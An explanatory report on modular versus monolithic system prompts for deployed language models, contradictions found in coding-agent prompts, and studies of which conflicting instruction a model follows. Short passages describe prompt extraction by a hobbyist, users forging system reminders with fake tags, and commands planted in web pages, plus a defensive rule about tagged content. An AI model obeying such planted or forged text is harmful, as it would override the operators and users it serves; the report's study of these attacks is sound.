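# Modular and monolithic instructions for deployed language models: reliability and conflicts between instructions

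## What are a deployed model's instructions, and in what ways can they be split?

A company that offers a language model as a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, gives it written instructions about who the assistant is, what it refuses, how it speaks and when it uses tools such as web search. Most of these instructions are in the system prompt, text that the company places before the conversation and that users usually don't see. The model generates its first reply as a continuation of the system prompt followed by the user's opening message.

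Some system prompts run to tens of thousands of words, and the people who maintain long ones tend to split them into parts. Engineers call the result "modular", but they use the word for at least four different arrangements. In two of these, the model may receive exactly the same text as it would if the prompt were undivided. Evidence that splitting helps the people who maintain the instructions is therefore not evidence that it changes what the model does.

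### Who writes the instructions

The company that makes a model usually writes the instructions for its own chatbot. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in *System prompts*, the index to its published prompts, that its apps start every conversation with a system prompt that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build on the model. A shop that builds an assistant on the API writes its own system prompt, so instructions can also come from the application developer.

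Users are a third author of instructions. They can enter standing requests in a chatbot's settings, such as for short answers or for an explanation of the reasoning every time, two examples given in in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), a Greek news report of May 2026. Some settings let users choose text that someone else wrote. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could pick from a menu, which added a passage written by OpenAI to the prompt. When the company's text conflicts with the user's, the company's generally takes priority.

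Outsiders can see only some of these instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, as companies that publish system prompts, and finds no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their frontier systems. The published prompts are also incomplete. Anthropic states that it publishes one version of its core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anna Neumann, Yulu Pi and Jat Singh analysed 1,309 real system prompts and ran user studies in which 89 percent of participants wanted more transparency about these prompts and 79 percent wanted some control over them, according to *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), a note from Neumann's research centre, RC Trust.

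### What the prompt does and what training does

Training is the other source of a model's behaviour. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model continues a text, and it takes time and money. A system prompt changes the text the model continues, but not the weights. A company can rewrite the prompt quickly, and the next conversation uses the new version.

This makes the prompt the natural place for urgent repairs. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI removed an instruction to speak bluntly and not to fear offending the politically correct, according to in.gr. The programmer Willison, who tracks such prompts, pointed out at the time that this line did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. The prompt is also the place for facts newer than the training data. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice that the company suspended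 access to two other models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, and that Claude knows of these events only from the notice.

Such repairs don't remove the cause of a problem that comes from training. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers where they were irrelevant. OpenAI explained in April 2026 that a training signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures, and that the habit had then spread beyond that personality. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) summarises the explanation. OpenAI added a rule to the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool, against mentioning such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. To deal with the cause, it retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered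 the training data.

A written rule always acts on a model that already has tendencies from training. An assistant whose prompt has no instructions on refusals will still refuse some requests, and its training will shape how it does so. When a model breaks a rule, another rule may have conflicted with it, or the rule may simply have been too weak to override the training.

### What the instructions contain, and how long they are

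A section, as the word is used from here on, is a part of a system prompt on one subject. Four subjects will recur: identity, refusals, tone and tool rules. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that carries the English text of the prompt, has a plain example of each in its version of 9 November 2026:

- Identity: "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5."
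- Refusal: "Claude does not write, explain, or work on malicious code".
- Tone: "Claude keeps responses focused, brief, and concise".
- Tools: "If web search is available, Claude uses it to find the product's label". This concerns doses of children's medicines. Without a label to go by, Claude is to give no number from memory.

Companies differ in which subjects their prompts cover. The blogger Anand compared the prompts of five chatbots and found a statement of identity in all five and a list of tools in four, but prohibitions on harmful content in only two. In a later comparison, the website AI World counted around 2,500 words on safety restrictions and user wellbeing in Claude Fable 5's prompt, while Grok and Alibaba's Qwen Plus had minimal prompts.

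The most widely reported figures on prompt length come from prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, got popular chatbots to reveal. Kevin Schaul wrote about them in a Washington Post article of 2026, *See the hidden rules behind AI*. According to in.gr's report on the article, the prompts ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. These figures are best treated as approximate, because text that a chatbot recites on request may contain gaps or errors.

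Prompt lengths also depend heavily on what is counted. The core prompt that Anthropic publishes for Opus 5 is more than 4,000 words long. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine*, a company's survey of about 250 leaked files, lists a leaked prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 33,800 words because it counts the full technical definitions of every tool. Some prompts have become shorter. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that Anthropic made the cut to its coding tool's prompt after finding that its newest models did better with less.

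### One text with headings

An invented example will make the four arrangements easier to compare. An online kitchenware shop gives its assistant this system prompt:

```
# Identity
You are the assistant of an online kitchenware shop.

# Refusals
Do not offer discounts that the shop has not advertised.
Always explain a refusal and give an alternative.

# Tone
Always answer in two sentences.

# Tools
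Look up the order before saying anything about its delivery.
```

When a customer asks for 20 percent off a pan, two sentences are just enough for the reply, one to refuse and say why and one to point to a similar pan in the sale. Another customer asks in a single message for a discount, a refund on a used knife and delivery by tomorrow morning, none of which the shop can offer. That reply needs three refusals, three explanations and three alternatives. They could all fit in two very long sentences, so the rules do not strictly contradict each other. But the model will probably leave something out, exceed the two-sentence limit, or write two sentences that are hard to read.

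The shop's prompt here is monolithic, meaning that people write and maintain it as one text. Its headings make it "modular" only in the weakest sense. The model receives the whole prompt, headings included, as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words into which software cuts text before a model processes it. As the model produces each token of its reply, it can draw on everything that came before, so the tone section can affect more than tone. Headings may still have some influence, since models are trained on many documents with headings, but experiments are needed to find out.

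Anthropic's published Opus 5 prompt has this shape, with its sections enclosed in tags such as "refusal_handling" and "tone_and_formatting". In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) looked at an earlier Claude prompt (16,739 words, according to theaidownload's copy of the article) and wondered whether such tags are more useful to the people who edit the prompt or to the model. The tags don't fully separate the instructions by subject. Instructions to be brief appear in the Opus 5 prompt's tone section and again in a separate block at the very end, and the refusal section adds that shorter replies are safer when a conversation feels risky.

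The same prompt also addresses a conflict similar to the shop's. Its section on political even-handedness allows Claude to decline a request for a one-word answer on a contested question and explain why such a short answer would be inadequate. Anthropic evidently saw that a demand for brevity could conflict with a duty to explain, and wrote in an exception. The shop could likewise allow a third sentence for refusals. When the instructions are all in one file, an editor only has to read it through and notice the conflict, and the model has both rules in its context in every conversation.

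### Separate files, one rendered prompt

Suppose the shop grows, and its lawyers take over the refusal rules while its marketing department takes over tone. Each section becomes a module, a section kept and edited as a separate file or component. Before the assistant goes live, a program joins the modules into the rendered prompt, the single text that the model receives.

*Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation* (Mahesh, 2026), a post by a Google engineer, shows how a program can join separate files into one set of instructions. The example is an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. Its short main file imports two shared modules, one on safety and one on tool use. The program inserts the text of both modules and fills in the name of the environment, for instance "production". It also checks whether a setting permits repairs. If so, the instructions allow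 the agent to recommend them, subject to human approval of destructive actions; otherwise, they forbid such recommendations. The model receives only the resulting text, which does not include the unused alternative or show where one file ended and the next began.

Egami and Hamasaki (2026) applied the same method on a larger scale in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content*. They had a language model divide each prompt in a public benchmark into role, background, requirements, example and output format. This produced 1,150 main files and 5,024 files in all, including modules. Rendering a main file gives back one complete prompt in Markdown, a plain-text format with headings. The division helps the software that later checks an answer, rather than the model that wrote it, because the software can take the requirements one module at a time.

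If the shop's four files render to the same characters as the old single file, the model receives the same tokens in the same order and assigns the same probability to every possible reply. Splitting the instructions into files therefore does not by itself make the model process them separately. It can affect behaviour only by leading people to write different text. This may well happen, because marketing can change "two sentences" to "one sentence" without opening the lawyers' file.

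Splitting the shop's prompt into files doesn't change the tension for the model, but it makes the tension harder for people to see because each file makes sense alone. The program that joins the files can check for a missing file or an empty blank, as Mahesh recommends, but the shop's prompt would pass because both files exist and are complete. To find the tension, somebody has to read the rendered prompt or test the assistant with a customer who wants three impossible things.

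An outsider who has only the rendered prompt cannot tell how its owners maintain it. Billions Network calls the leaked Claude prompt a monolith, which describes the text the model received but may not describe the files behind it. xAI reveals more about how it maintains its prompts, because it stores its public Grok prompts largely as Jinja templates, a common format for text with blanks to fill in and conditional sections. Anthropic's published prompt contains at least one blank, for the current date and time.

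Anthropic seems to add far more than a date when it assembles a prompt. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 included rules for when the model could use a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the published prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, does not mention the tool. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1, when asked about the tool, still described detailed rules for its use. The model attributed these rules to a series of blocks that follow the core prompt and vary with the features enabled in the session. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the published version is used in only some chats.

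### Modules that arrive during the conversation

In both arrangements so far, the text is complete before the customer types anything. An on-demand module, often called a skill, enters the model's context only when a task needs it. Mahesh recommends a permanent base prompt for identity and safety boundaries, plus a tool that lets the agent fetch further modules as it works. He argues that loading everything every time uses up tokens and adds distracting text. Another section covers the evidence on whether models do better this way.

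This kind of splitting does change what the model receives. The model starts with the base prompt and some means of finding the other modules. When it fetches a module, the new text joins the same sequence of tokens, but after the customer's messages and perhaps several of the model's own replies. From then on the model again works from one continuous text, and the old and new rules can affect each other as freely as if they had been together from the start.

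Suppose the shop keeps identity, tone and tools in the base prompt and moves the refusal rules into a module that the model fetches when needed. A customer who asks where a parcel is gets a two-sentence answer, and there is no tension because the model hasn't received the rule about explanations and alternatives. The tension appears only when a customer asks for something the shop will not do and the model fetches the module, so a tester who asks only delivery questions will not find it.

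The model can also fail in a new way, by not recognising that it is about to refuse something or that a module on refusals exists. It may then turn the customer down in two curt sentences and offer no alternative. It would still have obeyed every instruction it received, so a search of the conversation for conflicting rules would find none.

### Separate models and filters

A developer can also divide the work among several model calls, each with its own instructions, or add a filter before or after the model. Each model receives only its own prompt and whatever the developer passes along from the other steps. Of the four arrangements, only this one guarantees separate processing. For example, a tone rule cannot affect the decision to refuse if the model making that decision never receives the rule.

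The shop could have one model draft replies under the refusal rules and a second shorten them under the tone rule. The first model writes seven sentences that decline the discount, the refund and the early delivery, give reasons and suggest three alternatives. The second model cuts the reply to two sentences and probably drops the alternatives. Both models followed their prompts, but neither had both rules in its context. Someone would have to compare the draft with the final reply, or read the two prompts side by side, to find out why customers no longer hear about alternatives. The shop could avoid this by giving the second model the refusal rules too, but the instructions would then be less separate.

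Anthropic uses a version of this arrangement. It sends some queries meant for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, as a safeguard on topics such as cybersecurity, and says that the safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average. This division between models required extra text in the Opus 5 prompt, which has a section explaining the rerouting because a user may wonder why a different model is answering.

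Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that sort messages by type, which can trigger reminders to Claude on subjects such as cybersecurity, ethics or intellectual property. Another reminder, meant to help Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations, is added to the end of the user's message. Even when a separate program decides to send a reminder, the main model receives it as more text in the sequence it reads. Users can therefore forge reminders by typing their own tags and claiming that they come from Anthropic. The Opus 5 prompt addresses this with another instruction, which is that Claude should treat tagged content in the user's turn with caution, especially when it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values.

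## What contradictions have been found in real system prompts?

Real products have shipped with clashes much like the one in the invented kitchenware shop's prompt. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) made the most detailed search for them so far, in the system prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits a software project and runs commands on it. Mason released the study in March 2026 and a corrected version in October that withdraws some of the original claims.

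Mason took Claude Code's prompt from the package that users install and Codex CLI's from a file in its public code. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from separate functions as it runs, so Mason wrote a program that joined the pieces with every optional feature switched on. The result may be longer than any prompt a real user's model received.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
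| Mason's label | monolithic | flat | modular |
| Lines | 1,490 | 298 | 245 |
| Characters | 78,000 | 22,000 | 27,000 |
| Pairs of instructions tested against rules | yes | no | no |
| Models that read the prompt freely | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Findings from free reading | 116 | 15 | 21 |

"Flat" here means a simple prompt with no other prompts nested inside it. The three texts are not fully comparable. Claude Code's included descriptions of more than 15 tools, and Mason notes that companies differ in how much of this material they put in the prompt.

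### Testing pairs of instructions

Mason first split Claude Code's prompt into 56 consecutive blocks. Each block got labels for its subject (identity, security, tool use and so on), the topics or tools it governs, and whether it commands, forbids, advises or only informs.

The next step was to test pairs of blocks against five rules, which cover direct contradictions, overlaps in different words, verbatim copies, unclear priority, and instructions that depend on something elsewhere in the prompt without mentioning it. Mason calculates the full number of checks as 56 × 56 × 5, or 15,680, but this counts every pair twice and includes comparisons of each block with itself. Without these, the total would be 7,700. The labels reduce the work to 100 to 200 relevant pairs, because blocks with no topic in common need no comparison.

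This search found 21 patterns in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. Mason classes four of them as direct contradictions, all concerning TodoWrite, the agent's tool for keeping a task list. The general instructions were to "ALWAYS use" it and to use it "VERY frequently", but two later passages, on commits and pull requests, each contained a rule never to use it.

This is a hard conflict, meaning that no response can satisfy both instructions as written. Mason counted four contradictions from this one conflict because the prompt stated the general command in two blocks and the ban in two others, and each combination counted separately. A person reading the whole prompt would probably take the ban as an exception that somebody forgot to write into the general command. Adding that exception would remove all four contradictions. The next section covers what models do with such conflicts.

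Another 13 patterns are overlaps, which Mason describes as the same constraint restated in two or three places with subtle differences. Eight fit that description well. The rules to read a file before editing it, to avoid creating new files, to avoid emoji and to prefer dedicated tools over general commands each appear in a general section and again in the descriptions of two tools. The copies of the read-before-edit rule agreed when Mason checked them, so they had done no harm yet, but somebody could later edit one copy and miss the others.

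A few of the 13 look more like tensions than restatements, and these are closer to the shop's problem. Mason's list pairs the demand for concise answers with the overhead of keeping a task list, and separately with the web-search tool's rule about sources.

The last four patterns are milder. One is a conflict between advice to run tool calls in parallel and a commit procedure with a fixed order. Another involves plan mode, in which the agent prepares a plan before it changes anything. Plan mode restricts the file-editing tools, and a general rule forbids editing files through the command line, so the agent can't use either method. The designers of plan mode may have intended this, but it was not explicit in the prompt.

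Mason reports that a program could find 20 of the 21 patterns by comparing labels, without calling a language model. The paper is inconsistent about which pattern is the exception. It is the plan-mode gap in the text, but the tension between conciseness and the task list in the full list. The total is 20 either way. A bigger reservation is that the program would depend on labels written by a person.

 

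Once a block is labeled "governs TodoWrite" and "forbids", it is easy to find a block that requires the opposite, but somebody had to understand the text to label it. Mason's tool also uses a language model for three of its five rules. The 21 patterns that the study reports as its result are also the standard for judging its tool, so nobody knows how many faults the tool would miss in a new prompt.

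### Letting models read freely

Because a rule finds only the kind of fault it describes, Mason also gave each prompt to a series of language models, with a deliberately vague request to read it carefully and note anything interesting. Each model received the earlier findings, was told not to repeat them, and had to judge whether another model should read the prompt. Mason stopped once three models in a row had advised against another reading for Claude Code, and once one model had done so for each of the other two prompts.

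The readings produced 152 findings and cost about 27 cents in model fees. The findings for Codex CLI's prompt include that the assistant goes by both "GPT-5.2" and "Codex CLI", and that one heading has no text under it. Those for Claude Code's prompt include security questions that none of the five rules covered, such as whether an attacker could exploit the model's trust in system reminders. Many findings are minor, and the models gave 41 of the 152 the lowest of four grades, "curious", which means only that they had detected a pattern.

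The first version of the paper cited the use of several models and human review as safeguards against invented findings. The corrected version withdraws both claims. The models were told not to repeat earlier findings, so they could not confirm one another's results. Mason read the findings but did not record a verdict on each one, so there is no figure for how many are real. The correction also weakens the claim that different models find different kinds of fault, since one model run ten times would also produce varied findings if told not to repeat itself. Mason estimates that testing this with one model would cost under a dollar, but had not run the test.

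Models also miss conflicts between instructions. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a study of AI-written code, tested whether two models could identify conflicts between existing rules and new ones written to oppose them. One model identified nine of eleven conflicting pairs and the other identified five. In all five attempts, both missed a subtler conflict between a rule on preserving data types and a rule on invalid input, which had no words in common.

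Finding two conflicting passages seems to be harder than recognising that they conflict. In *Policy Central* (2026), which deals with police policies, one system recognised 23 of 26 conflicts when it was given both passages, but only 16 when it had to find the second passage itself. This result favours Mason's first method, which puts the two instructions side by side.

Mason also argues that a model working under a contradictory prompt cannot detect the contradiction, because the judgement that lets it carry on also hides the problem. The study gives little support for a strong version of this claim. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same model family that Claude Code runs on, was the first free reader of Claude Code's prompt. It contributed 21 findings, and Mason lists structural contradictions among the things it tended to notice. But reading a prompt for faults may be a different task from working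 under it, and Mason did not test models working under the prompt.

### Two faults in Gemini CLI's prompt

When a conversation outgrows the model's context, Gemini CLI has it summarised and continues from the summary. One module sets out a fixed form for the summary and treats the completed form as the agent's only memory of the earlier conversation. Another module describes save_memory, a tool that lets users store lasting preferences, but the form has no field for them. Mason concludes that the first summary is certain to delete those preferences. Each module makes sense alone, but nobody documented the requirements that one places on the other.

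"Certain" overstates the evidence. If the program also keeps the preferences in a file and restores them to the context afterwards, the user loses nothing. Mason reports no long session in which a preference disappeared.

The outside confirmation that Mason cites is also weak, because it concerns a different problem with the summarising system. Google had filed a top-priority bug about an endless loop and merged a fix in January 2026. The fix reordered the steps and limited the length of the text. It did not add a field for preferences, and the developers who reviewed it did not discuss preferences.

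The second fault is closer to the shop's. One rule requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, while another limits output to fewer than three lines and forbids "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason thinks an agent cannot obey both on any task that needs several tool calls. This is right if the limit covers everything the agent writes during the task. If it covers each message separately, one sentence fits easily, and the rules are at most in soft conflict, where a response could satisfy both but models often fail to.

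### Counts from project instruction files

Coding agents also read instructions from a project's own developers, in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent loads these files at the start of a session, and they guide it much as a system prompt does, though they are not strictly system prompts. Thousands of them are public, so researchers can count the contradictions in them.

In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), dos Santos, Costa and colleagues used a language model to look for conflicting instructions in 100 AGENTS.md files from popular projects. It flagged 28 files. One of the researchers checked each case and confirmed 16, a precision of 57 percent, compared with 82 to 93 percent for three other kinds of fault. In one confirmed case, the developers of the Inkline project told agents to put components in one directory and, under a later heading, to create new ones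 in another. The researchers did not look for conflicts that the model had missed, so the true number could be higher.

These conflicts were far more common in long files. The published percentages imply that 13 of the 16 files with conflicts had 200 lines or more. That is about 31 percent of the 42 long files in the sample, compared with 5 percent of the 58 shorter ones.

Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, looked at projects that keep separate instruction files for different agents. They drew 386 pairs of sections, each pair covering the same subject in two files from one project, and two people judged every pair. In 126 pairs the sections gave the same guidance in different words, and in 198 they complemented each other. The remaining 62, or 16 percent, diverged, so an agent would behave differently depending on which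 file it followed. For example, in Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md has agents check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a different program, Biome.

The researchers found no strictly contradictory pairs, while the first study found 16 conflicts in 100 files, but the two studies measured different things. The first looked for conflicts anywhere within one file. The second compared matching sections across files and counted a contradiction only if an agent could not follow both instructions, so it classed two different installation commands as divergent rather than contradictory. About half the pairs also concerned different parts of a project, where different rules may be correct. Because Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md while most other agents read AGENTS.md, divergence usually leads to two agents following different rules, rather than one model having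 a contradiction in its context.

### Does architecture determine the type of fault?

Mason argues that a prompt's structure correlates with the kind of fault it has. According to Mason, monolithic prompts grow as instructions are added over time, and they develop contradictions where subsystems meet. Modular prompts have faults in the gaps between modules, while flat prompts do less and are more consistent. Mason explains this with Conway's law, Melvin Conway's 1968 observation that a system's structure mirrors that of the organisation that built it. Claude Code's prompt reads to Mason like the work of separate teams who never tested their parts together.

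The study has only one prompt of each type, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from other differences between the three products. The prompts come from different companies, and the longest has about five times as many lines as the shortest. Claude Code's prompt also had more readers. Of its 116 findings, 72 came from the fourth reader onwards, and neither of the other prompts had a fourth reader. The seventh reader added 20 findings after the sixth had added only five, so stopping the other searches at a single "no" could easily have missed something.

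Size, rather than architecture, could explain much of the pattern. Doubling the number of instructions roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict, and the conflicts in the project files are concentrated in the long ones.

The fault types are also hard to tell apart. Gemini CLI's rules on explanation and brevity clash in much the same way as Claude Code's rules on the task list. In both cases, somebody wrote a general rule in one place and an incompatible one was written elsewhere. Mason attributes the first clash to modules and the second to a monolith, but a reader who didn't know the products could easily swap the labels. Mason also found three problems in all three prompts. They contain instructions for both persistence and caution, they only partly rank the different sources of instructions, and they have special modes whose rules may not fit the general ones.

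The label "monolithic" is doubtful for Claude Code. *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a catalogue of text extracted from the product by the software company Piebald, lists more than 500 separate pieces as of June 2026. Some belong to other agents or to utilities, but the program adds large portions of the main prompt only under certain settings. Mason's label, like the one on the leaked Claude prompt, fits only the extracted text.

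The evidence for Conway's law is equally indirect, because Mason infers the separate teams from the contradictions they are supposed to explain. Instructions can also become inconsistent without separate teams. In the files whose history Shanto and colleagues traced, the median number of authors was one.

In its limitations, the corrected paper now calls the link between architecture and fault type a hypothesis that needs testing on more prompts of each type. Its abstract and conclusion still state the link more firmly.

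Mason also examined only the text of the prompts and ran no agents under them. The study's highest severity grades are for faults "structurally guaranteed" to cause errors, but it did not show any such errors occurring. Mason cites an experiment, described in a later section, in which AI-written AGENTS.md files made coding agents less successful. That experiment offers at most indirect support, since it tested whole files rather than contradictions.

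### What the vendors have changed since

These prompts date from early 2026, and Claude Code's was changing while Mason studied it. Between versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71, it went from no sections to 12, and most of the tool descriptions moved from the prompt text to a separate part of the request to the model.

*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) shows that when Anthropic cut the general advice on tasks from five points to one in September 2025, it kept the instruction to plan with TodoWrite. A newer set of task tools later replaced TodoWrite. Ahmed, in *Claude Code Tasks*, dates the change to version 2.1.16, in January 2026, while *Claude Code Digest* (2026) gives version 2.1.142. Both could be right if the change reached some kinds of session first. In that case, some users of the version that Mason studied may never have had the contradiction in their model's context.

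Since version 2.1.268, Claude Code has left out TodoWrite and its replacements by default on newer models. Anthropic explains in its documentation that these models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Developers can still switch the tools on. Leaving out the tool removed the best-documented contradiction in a deployed prompt from most current sessions, whether or not anyone reconciled the rules.

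Codex CLI also has newer instructions than the GPT-5.2 prompt Mason studied. By 28 April 2026, Willison had noted a set written for GPT-5.5. Mason last checked Gemini CLI in February 2026, when the summary form in the public code still had no field for saved preferences.

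## Which instruction wins when two sections disagree?

Two contradictory sections can sit in a prompt for months without doing harm, because they matter only when both apply to the same request. Any reply the model then writes will violate at least one of them. AI companies have published rules for conflicts between instructions, but most concern instructions from different people.

### Ranking instructions by source

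In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed ranking instructions by source. The application developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then text from third parties, such as web pages. The researchers mainly wanted to stop attacks in which someone plants a command in such a page, but the ranking also settles ordinary disagreements between a company and its users.

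A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that sells cars. It should speak Spanish if a user asks, but if a user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should ignore the instruction if possible and refuse otherwise.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a longer ranking. In the edition of 27 October 2025, the top level consists of "root" rules, mostly prohibitions, which nobody can override. The next levels are OpenAI's system-level rules, which can vary between products, then developers' instructions, and then users' instructions. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which are defaults that even hints from the context can override. For instance, a request for realistic pirate talk overrides the guideline against swearing.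 Text from tools has no authority of its own.

A shop that builds its assistant on OpenAI's API writes its instructions at developer level, so they outrank its customers' requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, a store wants its assistant to steer people towards the store's products. When a user asks to buy a competitor's product, the assistant should decline and offer to describe similar ones from the store.

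Under the *Model Spec*, a model should disregard an instruction if it conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-ranked one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. OpenAI describes these rules as goals and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect them.

### Two sections with the same rank

Ranking instructions by source can't settle a conflict between two sections of one system prompt, because both have the same source, even if different departments wrote them. OpenAI's rule about later messages doesn't help either, since both sections arrive in the same message. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI's default is that the model should do nothing. A shop could not use that default, because its assistant has to give the customer some answer.

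That leaves four ways to break the tie: a written precedence rule, specificity, order, and the model's own judgement. The kitchenware shop can serve as an example again. Suppose its marketing department has shortened the answers and its lawyers have tightened the rule on refusals:

```
# Refusals
Refuse in one sentence and give the reason in a second.

# Tone
Always answer in one sentence.
```

A customer's request for 20 percent off a pan creates a hard conflict, because a refusal needs two sentences and the tone section allows only one.

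A precedence rule states which instruction prevails. If the prompt ranks refusal rules above tone rules, the customer should get a two-sentence refusal. Anyone who reads the prompt can predict this, but someone has to foresee which sections might conflict. The rule is also blunt, so if the lawyers later demand a full paragraph of explanation in refusals, that will prevail over the tone section too.

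Writing an exception into one of the rules, such as "Always answer in one sentence unless you are refusing", is narrower and removes the conflict. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 has such an exception for one-word answers on contested questions. Claude Code's instructions about its task list contradicted each other because they lacked one.

Specificity means that the narrower rule wins. The tone rule covers every reply and the refusal rule covers only refusals, so the refusal rule wins and the customer again gets two sentences. Lawyers often read statutes this way, assuming that whoever wrote the general rule did not have every special case in mind. But sometimes neither rule is narrower. If marketing had asked for one sentence only when the customer is on a phone, each rule would cover some replies that the other doesn't, and both would apply to a refusal sent to a phone customer.

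Order can favor either the earlier or the later rule. The tone section comes second, so the customer gets one sentence if the later rule wins and two if the earlier rule wins. When a program joins the prompt from separate files, the order may depend on something as arbitrary as the file names. A program that sorts them alphabetically puts "refusals" before "tone". If marketing renamed its tone file "answers", the two sections would change places and the other rule could win, although nobody had edited either rule.

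Finally, the model can judge what the shop would want. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks the model to look for conflicts and resolve them in line with what "the higher-level authority and overall purpose of the scenario imply". Two sentences seem better for the shop, since a bare "no" may annoy the customer, but one might be better if the assistant works by text message. Judgement can deal with cases nobody foresaw, but the shop can't tell from its prompt what the model will decide.

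### What order does in practice

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran the largest experiment on these questions. They pointed out that earlier studies compared whole sources of instructions, which differ in several ways at once. A system prompt comes first, the software marks it with a special role, and it reads like a policy. If a model ignores it, any of these could be the reason.

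The researchers therefore kept the text of each instruction fixed and varied only how they delivered it. They used 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together. In one scenario, every instruction required a different style of capital letters for the names in a data file. A program then checked which instruction the model followed.

They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Twelve were from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The Qwen models ran both with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer), which made 26 combinations of model and mode. Together these produced almost 1.9 million replies. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

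| Result, lowest to highest within each family | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of two lines in the system message wins | 24–36% | 11–23% | 29–33% |
| First of two lines in a user message wins | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of the same two lines wins when each has its own message | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Line in the system message wins against a line in a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
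| Reply follows priority numbers attached to the lines | 51–77% | 51–99% | 92–94% |

The test in the top row is the closest to a conflict between two sections of a system prompt. Both lines were in the system message, the first labelled as the operator's policy and the second as the workspace configuration. The second line lost most of the time in all 26 combinations. The "policy" label may have helped the first line a little, but the models showed the same preference in user messages, where the researchers tested the lines in both orders.

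If the shop used one of these models, the model would probably follow the refusal rule over the tone rule simply because the refusal rule comes first. Programmers might expect the opposite, since in many configuration files a later setting overrides an earlier one.

When the two lines arrived in separate messages, the first line's share of wins fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and the later message won in 16 of the 26 combinations. So a developer who sends each module as a separate message may change which rule wins, even if the wording stays the same. Splitting the prompt into files that produce the same final text cannot have this effect. The experiment used a user's instruction and a saved note rather than two company modules, so the size of the effect could differ for modules.

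The ranking by source usually failed in the Qwen families, where a line in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later messages, but it usually held on gpt-oss. The gpt-oss figures are somewhat inflated because those models often took no action at all. If those replies count as failures, the larger gpt-oss model followed the system message 51 percent of the time and the smaller one 35 percent.

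The special role of the system message could even be a disadvantage. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the same policy won more often as labelled text in a user message than in the system message, in every combination. Laddha and colleagues note that this may be because the software also puts the tool descriptions in the system message, next to the policy. Their experiment can't separate the effect of those descriptions from the effect of the system message's role.

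These results are limited because most of the instructions were single lines that AI agents wrote for the study, and the study did not test the hosted models behind products such as ChatGPT or Claude.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect of order. The study added a contradictory requirement to writing tasks such as emails and stories, either before or after the requirement it contradicted. The models were more likely to satisfy the later one, even though both were in the same message.

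The position of the task may explain part of the difference. The instructions in *ConInstruct* began with the task, such as writing an email to a software developer, and then listed requirements. A contradictory requirement at the end could easily look like a correction. Consistent with this explanation, Laddha and colleagues found that on Qwen 3 the later of two lines won less often, by 17 to 29 points, when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Sections of a system prompt normally all come before the user's task, so the preference for the first line seems more relevant to them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also used different models and kinds of instruction. A company that relies on order should test it on the model it uses.

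### Preferences for one instruction over another

Which instruction a model follows also depends on what the instructions ask for. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements. In one pair, one instruction asked for at least ten sentences and the other for fewer than five.

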